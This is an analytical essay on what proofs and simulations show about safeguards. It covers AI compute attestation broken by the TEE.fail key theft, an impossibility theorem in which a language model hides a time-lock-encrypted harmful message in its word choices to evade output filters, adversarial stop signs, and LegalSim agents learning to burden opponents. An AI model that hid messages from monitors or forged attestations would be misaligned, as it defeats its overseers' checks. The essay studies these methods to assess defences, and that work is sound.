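The theorems give conditions under which selection "favours" the auditing genie. "Favours" means only that a single user of the auditing genie is more likely to convert everyone else than a single user of the other genie would be. The conditions hold in this example, yet a single user of the auditing genie converts the whole village only about once in 20,000 attempts. Every four extra villagers make success roughly ten times rarer. The village also has a limited pool of resources, so another theorem restricts the result to communities small enough to convert before the pool runs out. Size here counts only villagers with independent information, so a large village counts as small if everyone repeats the same gossip.

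The proof checker Lean has verified the rule for which genie is favoured, the proof that Lewis-Sandy's conditions are sufficient, and a limit on how hard the tipping point is to reach. Three hypotheses remain, the most important being that the auditing genie's advantages at shares *x* and 1 − *x* add up to at least zero for every *x*. This doesn't follow from the model's basic parameters, though Lewis-Sandy gives conditions that ensure it for four families of thresholds. Where it fails, the approval-seeking genie may be favoured instead. The second hypothesis is that the advantage changes smoothly enough with *x*, which ordinary distributions of thresholds ensure. The third concerns a factor in an approximate formula for the waiting time, and no verified result depends on it.

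Lean can check what follows from the description of the village, but not whether real users resemble the villagers. The model assumes that villagers can eventually tell when a wish has gone wrong, which would be false for an AI system that hides its failures well. It also treats every user of the auditing genie as equally good evidence, including those who have learned nothing about it. Lewis-Sandy acknowledges that weaker evidence from such users could delay the spread.

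Even if these assumptions hold, a genie that never chooses an action its audit scores as worse than refusing can still leave the village worse off if the audit gives harms the wrong weights. For example, a villager might wish for enough gold to buy out a dishonest merchant. Refusing leaves 2 units of harm from deceit, while granting the wish replaces them with 4 units of harm from greed. If the audit gives deceit a weight of 1 and greed a weight of 0.1, the weighted harm is 2 for refusing and 0.4 for granting, so the genie grants the wish, which doubles the harm for villagers who weigh deceit and greed equally.

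Lewis-Sandy finds that a genie with such an audit can still take over if it is much more useful to individuals than its rival, by about 0.8 in the units above. Otherwise, the village doesn't adopt it, so the failure is at least visible. After a takeover, nobody is left using the other genie for comparison, and nothing in the model corrects the audit.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

The Wi-Fi standard WPA2 had much stronger security proofs. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key, then encrypts data with that key. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes a 2005 proof that this handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as a device never reuses a packet number with the same key.

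Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven found a way to make devices reinstall a key they were already using. A device installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends an acknowledgement. If an attacker blocks the acknowledgement, the access point sends the third message again. The device then reinstalls the same key, which resets its packet counter to zero, so it encrypts new data with a stream of random-looking digits that it has already used. An attacker who can guess the content of one message can work out those digits and use them to read another.

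Both theorems remained true. The key stayed secret, as the first proof guarantees, but that proof doesn't cover how often a device installs the key. The second proof assumes that packet numbers never repeat under one key, and the handshake let an attacker make them repeat. According to Green, researchers had examined the two parts closely, but apparently nobody had examined them together. The standard was also hard for outsiders to obtain and had no formal description of the handshake's states. Phones running Android 6 made matters worse by installing an all-zero key in response to the repeated message.

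Different people may also analyse the parts of an AI safeguard separately. One team might prove that nobody can alter entries in an inspection log, and another might prove that developers comply if the log is accurate. Neither proof would rule out a developer getting false entries recorded in the first place.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Several proposals for checking AI developers rely on trusted hardware, the secure enclaves mentioned earlier. An enclave can sign an attestation, a statement of which code it is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a regulator could then check the code remotely while the data stay private. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews ways to verify compliance with AI rules and treaties, and rates attestation as still needing research and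 development. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers attestation as a way to prove which model produced a given answer, and reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service.

Cryptographic proofs don't normally cover an attacker who steals the key. In 2025, researchers demonstrated several attacks that extract secrets from trusted hardware through a device attached to the machine's memory. One of them, TEE.fail, can obtain the keys that sign attestations, using equipment that costs less than $1,000 according to *Attestable Audit* (2026). An attacker with such a key can forge a convincing attestation for code that never ran in the protected area. SecurityWeek reports that the attack works against Intel's and AMD's hardware, and that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI workloads.

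AMD and Intel had already excluded physical attacks from their products' security guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this exclusion as the reason for planning no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves Intel's exclusion in place. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are meant to address. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), hardware designers have accepted weaker physical protection in exchange for speed, so customers also have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines.

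Excluding this attacker is reasonable for a customer whose cloud company has no reason to cheat. It is a problem for a regulator if the company or government under inspection owns the machines, because that owner is the attacker the regulator is worried about. The regulator also can't easily tell where a machine is, because a standard attestation doesn't reveal the hardware's location to someone checking it remotely (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

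Suppose that inspectors in the audit model rely entirely on attestations, and that a perfect forgery costs 1. A developer who skips the test then gains 10 − 1 = 9. To deter this, the regulator has to make forgery cost more than 10, for example by guarding the machines. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party host them, and suggests cloud companies for the role. But a cloud company that develops AI itself, as Google does, would not be neutral when its own models are under inspection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also states that tightly guarded sites resist these attacks better, and notes that removing the underlying weakness would require changes to the processors.

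Other designs depend less on the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a design that requires physical security but no newly designed chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) examines sensors that measure a machine's power use from outside, so that the readings don't pass through hardware the operator controls. It is not yet known how well such sensors work against an operator who is trying to fool them.

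Trusted hardware can still help a regulator who controls access to the building where it is kept. Without that control, an attestation is weak evidence if the owner has a strong reason to cheat.

### Failures that proofs prevented

The best evidence in favour of proofs comes from software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. Their developers had used proof checkers to verify the working code as well as the design. The study found 16 bugs.

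| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before safely writing the new version, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the code had passed |
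| Protocols | 0 | None found |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code to switch off the protection against repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this. The tool bugs are more worrying in one respect, because they cast doubt on whether a computer has checked the proof at all. IronFleet's build tool could approve a program containing a plainly false statement.

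A protocol here is the set of rules by which the servers agree on the data, and it is notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, and each system had at least one. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. But finding no protocol bugs after such a long search is good evidence that verification worked where developers applied it.

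Verification works because a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the checking tool has a matching mistake that hides it. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing and so has a commercial interest in the limits of proofs, estimates that implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, would have had many orders of magnitude more bugs without a formal specification to start from.

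Proofs also make it easier to look for the remaining failures, because anyone writing a proof has to state its assumptions. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were mostly where verified and unverified software meet, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Their tests of those places detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. In the Wi-Fi case, the condition that the attack violated was already an explicit assumption of the encryption proof, and engineers could restore it by making devices install each key only once.

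A regulator could test the assumptions behind a proved safeguard in the same way, though some are easier to test than others. An engineer can interrupt a disk while it is saving data and see what is lost. The Two Genie Game requires that users can tell when an AI system has failed them, which is much harder to test because the failures that matter most are the ones users haven't noticed.

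## What does a failure inside a simulation show?

A failure inside a simulation shows that a safeguard doesn't withstand every adversary in that simulation. It is good evidence about real use only if a real attacker could make the same move without too much effort, expense or risk, and if a sound safeguard would have passed the simulation. A failure can therefore be more conclusive than a pass, but failures are also easy to contrive.

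Three kinds of result count as negative here. In a successful attack, an adversary in the model defeats the safeguard. An impossibility theorem proves that no safeguard of a certain type can work under stated assumptions. In an empty search, researchers look for an attack and find none, so the safeguard passes.

### What one successful attack refutes

A single exception makes a robustness claim false, however many cases support it. In the audit model, the concealment method that costs 3 leaves a developer 1 better off, so the claim that the audit deters every developer who can conceal a skipped test is false. The regulator could still make a narrower claim.

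We can learn little about real developers from the same case until someone checks whether such a method of concealment exists and how much it costs. If it cost 4.5 instead of 3, the developer would lose 0.5 by using it, and the audit would work.

The failure could also be an artefact of the simulation. Suppose the program lets developers see whether an inspector is coming before they decide whether to run the test. They would skip the test whenever nobody was coming, which is 70 percent of the time, and the audit would fail in the simulation. That failure would result from the order of moves in the program, and it would apply to real audits only if real inspectors also announce their visits.

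### Lenders that pass every check

Banks commonly test each AI component separately. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by researchers at the bank Santander, proves that every component can pass its own check while the bank as a whole breaks a rule about its overall results.

Their counterexample has two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. The bank has only short credit histories for one group, so its estimates for that group are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

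score = estimated creditworthiness − *λ* × uncertainty.

The simulated lender approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold, where the score is the applicant's estimate minus *λ* times the uncertainty of that estimate. The local check requires that applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every component passes it every time. In the paper's simulation, *λ* starts at about 0.3, and the uncertainty is 0.30 for applicants with long histories and 0.65 for those with short ones. If two applicants both have an estimate of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.45, the one with the long history scores 0.51 and gets the loan, while the other scores 0.405 and doesn't. Over many applicants, the approval rates of the two groups diverge, which breaks any rule that limits the difference.

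This refutes the inference from "every component passes" to "the bank complies". De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues claim only this, and they say the proof doesn't show that every population of agents will fail. The example also has less to do with collective behaviour than the paper's title suggests. It works with a single component, because that component's approval rates already differ between the groups. The local check misses the difference because it covers only procedure, not outcomes.

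In the simulation, 200 components make decisions over 400 steps. The gap in approval rates grows from 0.05 to 0.41, eight times the permitted level, without any violation of the local check. But this growth was built into the simulation's settings. According to the text, the components become more averse to uncertainty in response to a shared signal about losses. In the listed settings, however, the increase is a random draw that averages 0.012 per step, so the penalty on short histories keeps growing regardless of how the loans turn out.

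The test of the proposed remedy was equally easy. A monitor reads the true gap directly and applies a proportional correction whenever the gap exceeds the limit, which holds the gap at 0.052. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call this rule idealised and don't expect effects of the same size in real banks.

### Loopholes in a simulated court

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) searched for attacks instead of constructing one. A simulated plaintiff and defendant choose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A program applies the procedural rules, and a simulated judge rules at random with fixed tendencies. A permissive judge grants 65 percent of motions, while a strict one grants 35 percent and punishes abuse more readily. The players range from hand-written rules to a program that learned by trial and error over 300 practice cases.

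Badhe reports that the players found harmful sequences of legal moves. In one, a party keeps requesting documents and makes settlement offers in between. Each request is too modest to attract a penalty, but together they drive up the opponent's costs.

This is unsurprising given the reward used in training, which adds 0.20 for each unit of burden on the learning program's opponent and subtracts only 0.01 for each unit of the program's own cost or burden. A program trained this way will burden its opponent in almost any court that allows it.

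The measure of harm is also too sensitive. The exploit score includes

0.35 × (opponent's fees ÷ own fees) + 0.25 × (opponent's burden ÷ (1 + own burden)),

plus terms for settlement offers in weak cases and for penalties received. LegalSim flags a case when the score reaches 0.6. If two evenly matched parties have equal fees and a burden of 9 each, these two terms alone come to 0.575, so an ordinary dispute is close to a flag. In the main results, LegalSim flagged 96 to 100 percent of cases for every type of player, although a breakdown by judge gives rates as low as 70 percent. The hand-written rules, which had searched for nothing, had the highest average score as plaintiff, 40, and won only 25 percent of their cases, counting a settlement as half a win. The trained program scored 1.3 and won 74 percent.

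Badhe also writes that stricter sanctions reliably lower exploit scores. The published averages don't support this. The average score is 24.6 when the judge's tendency to impose sanctions is 0.10 and 25.7 when it is 0.90, each with a margin of error of about 8.

LegalSim can still suggest where to look for failures in real courts. A court could search its records for long runs of document requests that each stay just below the level that draws a penalty. Badhe says a central limitation is that the simulation isn't grounded in real judicial data or case law. The simulated judge also never learns, whereas a real one might lose patience by the tenth request.

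### A theorem against filters

An impossibility theorem can rule out safeguards that nobody has built yet. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove one about output filters, programs that read a language model's answer and either pass or block it. They show that for every language model, there is a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model does.

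The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can create quickly but anyone else needs a long series of steps to solve. The maker multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solution is the remainder when a number *r* raised to the power 2*ᵗ* is divided by *n*. Outsiders have to start with *r* and square repeatedly, *t* times in all. The maker can take a shortcut by first replacing 2*ᵗ* with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If the primes are enormous and *t* is large, only the maker can find the solution quickly. In a small example, *n* is 7 × 11 = 77, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. An outsider squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16.

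A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among plausible next words. The second model replaces them with an encrypted harmful message, locked by such a puzzle. Because the encrypted message looks random, the resulting text looks ordinary. The measure of harm recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle and rates the answer by how harmful the hidden message is.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter has limited computing time, and that it sees only prompts and answers. The model and the measure of harm are constructed for the proof. The measure stands for the answer's effect on the world, so nobody needs to calculate it in practice. The theorem rules out a single efficient filter that works for every model and every kind of harm, but it doesn't show that filters fail on any model now in use.

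Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They accept that the models in their proofs can be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason to look for hidden messages in real models' answers, but it doesn't widen what the theorem covers.

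The theorem does not rule out several practical safeguards. Ball and colleagues note that filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as when an AI agent tries to send out a password in plain text. The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards that examine a model's internal workings, because it gives the filter no access to them. A program that paraphrased each answer would probably destroy a message hidden in the exact choice of words. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about rewriting, but it applies only to users' prompts, and only to edits that a hidden watermark could survive. A designer can also restrict a model to short answers from a fixed list, which leaves little room for a puzzle.

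### Altered stop signs

A search that finds no failures can mislead, as a dispute about self-driving cars shows. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a neural network misreads it. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested whether such alterations could hide a stop sign from a moving car. They altered pictures of signs by three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 29 percent of the signs altered by one method, compared with 65 percent of unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 27 and 28 percent, so the alteration had almost no effect.

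A car's camera captures a sign from many distances as the car approaches, so Lu and colleagues reasoned that the car would recognise the sign in most frames. In a small road test, the detector classified one altered sign as a sports ball, but only in two frames. They concluded that people might not need to worry about altered signs in many real circumstances.

Lu and colleagues' measurements were informative about the attacks they tried. But each of those attacks designs an image for a single view, so their search could hardly have found one designed for many views. They asked whether anyone could make such an image and conceded that their method of attacking the detector was not ideal, but the paper's title left out that uncertainty.

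On 17 July, Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, challenged "a claim from last week" by publishing images on OpenAI's website that fooled a neural network across many scales and angles. Athalye confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile. When one altered picture of a cat was enlarged by 0.2 percent, the network recognised the cat again. The new attack instead searched for a picture that fooled the network on average over many random changes of view.

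Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, extended the method to solid objects. They choose a surface pattern *x* to maximise

the average, over views *t*, of log *P*(wrong label | *t*(*x*)),

while keeping the visible change small. Here *t*(*x*) is the object as the camera sees it from a particular angle and distance and in a particular light, and *P* is the probability that the network gives to the chosen wrong label. They 3D-printed a turtle and took 100 photographs of it. The network saw a rifle in 82 of them, something else that was wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2.

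The turtle refuted the idea that a changing viewpoint protects neural networks in general, but it didn't settle the question about cars. It fooled a classifier, which labels a picture, whereas a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a street scene. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reported that two standard detectors found another group's altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper said there was "currently no evidence" of patterns that fool detectors, but it didn't claim that detectors were immune.

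Two months later, three of the same four researchers produced the evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made a stop sign with a strong, plainly visible pattern. A detector found one version of it in 1 of 35 frames in front of trees, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign. The same detector found it in 22 of 24 frames against the sky at close range.

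### From a fooled detector to a fooled car

Attacks on driving systems have succeeded in some tests and failed in others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports signs that consistently misled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested published attacks in a simulation of a complete driving system. The best attack fooled the detector 71 percent of the time, yet the car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles an hour, because it had always registered the sign before it needed to brake. They then redesigned the attack to account for the whole driving system, and the rate of violations rose by about 70 percentage points.

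Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks. However, some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car.

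One likely reason for the low rate is that these cars remember a sign from the moment they recognise it until they pass it. To hide a real sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas a false sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent:

| Chance that the attack works at each moment | Hides a real sign throughout | Makes the car register a false sign |
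|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |

A detector that fails half the time could thus be nearly harmless against one attack and nearly useless against the other.

The effort an attack takes also matters. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences against altered inputs had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, so a defence against subtle patterns on the sign does little to stop them.

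### Do failures teach more than passes?

If a mechanism is claimed to resist every attack, one realistic attack that succeeds in a simulation disproves the claim. A search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove the claim, because a better search might find one, as happened with the stop signs and with the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. A successful attack also gives designers something specific to repair.

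We learn much less from a failure that was easy to produce. For example, the audit model fails if the fine is set at 30, because the expected fine is then 9 and skipping the test gains 10. This shows that low fines don't deter, which was clear without a simulation. The lenders' ever-growing penalty and the court's oversensitive score also make failure easy to produce.

Running the simulation on a case where the safeguard ought to work can reveal a fault in the program. If a simulated audit still fails when inspectors come every time, catch everything and impose a ruinous fine, the program probably has a fault. Badhe could have had two cooperative parties settle a simple dispute and checked whether LegalSim flagged them. A safeguard that holds up can be more informative than a failure that took little effort to produce, for instance when a team that has broken several similar safeguards makes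 a serious attempt on a new one and can't break it.

Selective publication distorts the evidence from both passes and failures. Suppose 20 teams attack a weak safeguard and each has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw. On average, 14 teams find nothing, and if journals print only passes, readers see 14 reports in the safeguard's favour. Now suppose the safeguard is sound, but each team's simulation has a 5 percent chance of reporting a failure because of some artefact. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one team reports a failure, and if journals print only failures, readers see only these false reports.

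Readers can rerun a published attack, and if it works, it refutes the universal claim, however many failed attempts went unreported. Readers who see only a pass have no such check, because they can't rerun an attack that nobody published. But unreported failures make attacks look more reliable than they are. They may explain part of the gap between 51.6 and 6.67 percent in the car tests, although the original papers also attacked mostly academic systems, which probably explains more of it.

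De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that an institution testing its own safeguards has an incentive to find that they work. For field trials, they propose registering hypotheses in advance, giving outside academics the right to publish whatever they find, and opening the raw records to regulators. Attackers could adopt similar rules. If a team registers how many attacks it will try and then reports them all, readers can tell one success in three attempts from one in three hundred.

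## How much do results depend on modelling choices?

Some results change greatly when a researcher alters a detail that looks trivial. In one experiment, turning two sentences of instructions into a bullet list cut cooperation between simulated players from 98 to 23 percent. Other changes that look just as trivial make no difference, and it's hard to predict which ones will matter.

### Changing the numbers

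In the audit model, a developer gains 10 by skipping the test, but in practice nobody knows this figure. If the gain is instead equally likely to be anything from 5 to 25, the audit deters only the half of developers who gain less than the expected fine, which is still 15. This range is also a judgement, and if it were 5 to 15, the same audit would deter almost every developer.

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one number at a time and leaves the rest at their usual values. The table shows this for the audit model, with a range for each of the four numbers.

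| Number | Usual value | Range | Expected fine minus gain at the worst end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection probability | 0.3 | 0.25–0.35 | 2.5 |
| Detection rate | 1 | 0.7–1 | 0.5 |
| Fine | 50 | 40–60 | 2 |
| Gain from skipping | 10 | 8–12 | 3 |

Every figure in the last column is positive, so the audit passes all four checks. But if all four numbers take their worst values at once, the expected fine is 0.25 × 0.7 × 40 = 7 and the gain is 12, so the developer skips the test. The audit fails in 5 of the 16 ways to combine the ends of the four ranges.

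Global sensitivity analysis varies all the numbers together, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations. It then works out how much of the variation in the result comes from each number. A common measure for an input *X* and a result *Y* is

*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*),

the share of the variance in *Y* that *X* accounts for by itself. If *Y* is 1 when the audit deters the developer and 0 when it doesn't, each of the four inputs accounts for 16 percent of the variance across the 16 combinations. The other 35 percent comes from inputs acting together, and changing one number at a time can't detect it.

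Varying only the starting point tests much less than it seems to, because the payoffs determine which way a system moves. In the version of the audit model where developers imitate one another, skipping dies out whether 1 percent or 99 percent of developers skip at first. A researcher could try a thousand starting points without learning whether the fine is large enough. The 64 starting points in the misinformation game by Li and colleagues had the same weakness. Varying the starting point is a real test only if a model can end in more than one way, as in the media game by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, which cycled from one initial mixture and collapsed from another.

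### Changing who moves when

A well-known warning about structural assumptions comes from *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (Nowak and May, 1992), which puts a player on every square of a large board. In each round, a player either cooperates with all eight neighbours or defects against all of them. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and, in the main version, 1 from playing itself. A defector earns *b* from each cooperating neighbour, and nobody earns anything from a defector. After each round, every player adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

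When *b* is between 1.8 and 2, a player with at least two cooperating neighbours earns more by defecting. Even so, cooperators settled at about 32 percent of the players from almost any starting mixture, though cooperators and defectors kept displacing each other across the board.

In this game, all the players change strategy at the same time. When Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, let them change at different times, every player ended up defecting.

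A straight boundary between cooperators and defectors helps explain why. When *b* is 1.9, a defector at the boundary has three cooperating neighbours and earns 5.7. A cooperator at the boundary earns 6, from itself, the two cooperators beside it and the three behind it. The defectors at the boundary therefore switch to cooperating when they update. If they all switch together, the cooperators advance by one row. But if only one has switched so far, the defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours each and earn 7.6. No cooperator next to the new cooperator earns more than 7, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting at its next update.

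By the same arithmetic, timing doesn't matter at such a front if *b* is below 1.75. The defectors beside the convert then earn 4*b*, which is less than 7, so they become cooperators too and the front advances even if players take turns. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation* with many more versions of the game, including ones in which players moved at different times, sat at random positions or sometimes copied a less successful neighbour. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted for a range of values of *b*. This supported a narrower claim than the original, that living near one another can sustain cooperation if the temptation to defect is moderate. The elaborate patterns depended on everyone moving at the same time.

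The 32 percent figure had also survived changes to the starting mixture, which is another reason not to take much comfort from that kind of check. Simultaneous moves are easy to program, so a modeller may adopt them without noticing that they are an assumption. A simulation in which every AI company revises its safety policy at the end of each period has simultaneous moves, as Nowak and May's model did. That may be appropriate if a regulator sets a common deadline, but not if companies watch one another and react whenever they choose.

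### Changing how a persona is written

When language models play the actors in a simulation, the text of their instructions is a modelling choice. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this text matters in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Pairs of identical language models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each version of the instructions. The players' persona, a short description of who they are, told them to maximise their long-term payoff, study the opponent for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as plain prose, as a bullet list and as a table.

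In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues reported that two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with a bullet list than with prose. They repeated and extended the work that October. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation rates of 98.2 percent with prose, 97 percent with a table and 23.0 percent with bullets. The difference between prose and bullets was 75.2 points, with a 95 percent interval of 62.0 to 88.3.

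The three texts aren't perfectly equivalent. The prose mentions staying competitive at the end of a longer sentence, while the bullet list gives it a separate line. But the table does too, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time when given the table, so that difference can't be the whole explanation. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read after one retry as a defection, so a format that produced more garbled answers would have looked less cooperative.

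Ye and colleagues also varied how the instructions described the game (in neutral, moral or risk-related terms) and how they presented the history of earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
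| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that format hardly matters, even though the results with GPT-5.2 and Claude suggest that it can decide the outcome.

A whole simulation can be more or less sensitive to modelling choices than tests of a single agent suggest. In the October work, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed programs: tit for tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Replacing prose with bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 points when two copies played each other. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but shrank from 10 points to 1 for DeepSeek.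 It may have grown because two players who react to each other can turn a small initial difference into lasting cooperation or retaliation.

Interaction can also hide an effect. Replacing prose with the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points on average against the fixed programs, but by only 1 point when two copies played each other. Someone who looked only at the pairs would have thought GPT-5.2 responded to the two texts the same way.

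### An echo chamber and an audit that changed its mind

The second experiment by Ye and colleagues is closer to the open-ended societies that researchers use to test rules. One hundred agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation used a simulated social network for 15 rounds. They saw posts only from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The main measure, assortativity, is 0 if agents interact without regard to opinion and 1 if they interact only with those who share theirs.

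Rewriting the agents' profiles from bullets to prose lowered assortativity by 0.194 for GPT-5.2, a large drop given typical values of around 0.25 in the May runs. Under both versions, the agents took the same kind of action 99.7 percent of the time, but they chose the same agent to repost or reply to only 55 percent of the time. The share of interactions between agents with the same opinion fell by 5 percentage points, so the size of the effect depends on the measure. For Claude and DeepSeek, the change in assortativity was too small to distinguish from chance.

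The echo chamber finding held up better. In the May experiments, Ye and colleagues gave the best-connected positions to agents who supported regulation, agents who opposed it, a mixture of the two, or agents chosen at random. Under all four arrangements, between 69 and 76 percent of interactions stayed within groups, so the echo chamber persisted, though its strength varied. Whether it existed did depend on how the network began. When neighbours' opinions were only weakly related at the start, 46 percent of interactions stayed within groups, compared with about 54 percent when they were more closely related.

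Two findings about GPT-5.2 changed between May and October. In May, Ye and colleagues found that showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, they found a significant effect for activity but not for the number of posts. The two papers used different statistical tests, but that can't explain the reversal, because the estimated effect of showing more posts fell from 0.030 to 0.001. Sensitivity analyses therefore need to be repeated as much as the main results do.

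Ye and colleagues propose a "Social Simulation Audit Card" for reporting such checks. The researcher

1. states the claim and what would count as preserving it;
2. lists the changes to try, and says whether each one corresponds to a meaningful difference in the world;
3. records the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria before seeing any results;
4. reports the size and uncertainty of each effect;
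5. limits the claim to what survived.

The claim then gets one of four verdicts. It is robust if it holds under every change tested, with enough coverage and precision. It is scope-limited if it holds only under some of the meaningful conditions, and implementation-sensitive if a choice such as the format of a persona overturns it. It is inconclusive if the evidence is too thin. Ye and colleagues judged the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive. They judged the claim that the echo chamber exists to be scope-limited in May and inconclusive in October, because they had never fixed a threshold for what counts as an echo chamber.

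At the card's second step, a researcher whose result disappears after some change can call the change meaningful and claim a narrower scope, instead of admitting that the result was an artefact. Some changes could be classed either way. Ye and colleagues class the number of posts an agent sees as an implementation detail, although real platforms decide how much to show their users. The card requires researchers to record the classification before the runs, which removes much of the temptation to choose whichever one saves the result.

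### Personas that override payoffs

A safeguard that works through penalties can be tested only on actors who respond to penalties. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) found in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* that simulated actors often don't. Language models played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chose between a green action and a selfish or passive one. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution, lax regulation and cheap goods.

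Manoranjan and Gaikwad used four small open models. Agents with personas that described their role and motives almost never reached the polluting outcome in those 12 scenarios, even when they were given the full payoff table. With the payoff table but no personas, the smaller Qwen model reached it in 65 percent of runs and the larger one in 90 percent. The Llama and Mistral models never reached it under any condition.

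Unlike the agents with a persona, those without one were told to act strategically, so part of the effect may come from that instruction. The result still matters for research on safeguards, because a simulated industrialist who avoids polluting even when it is profitable would make almost any environmental rule look effective.

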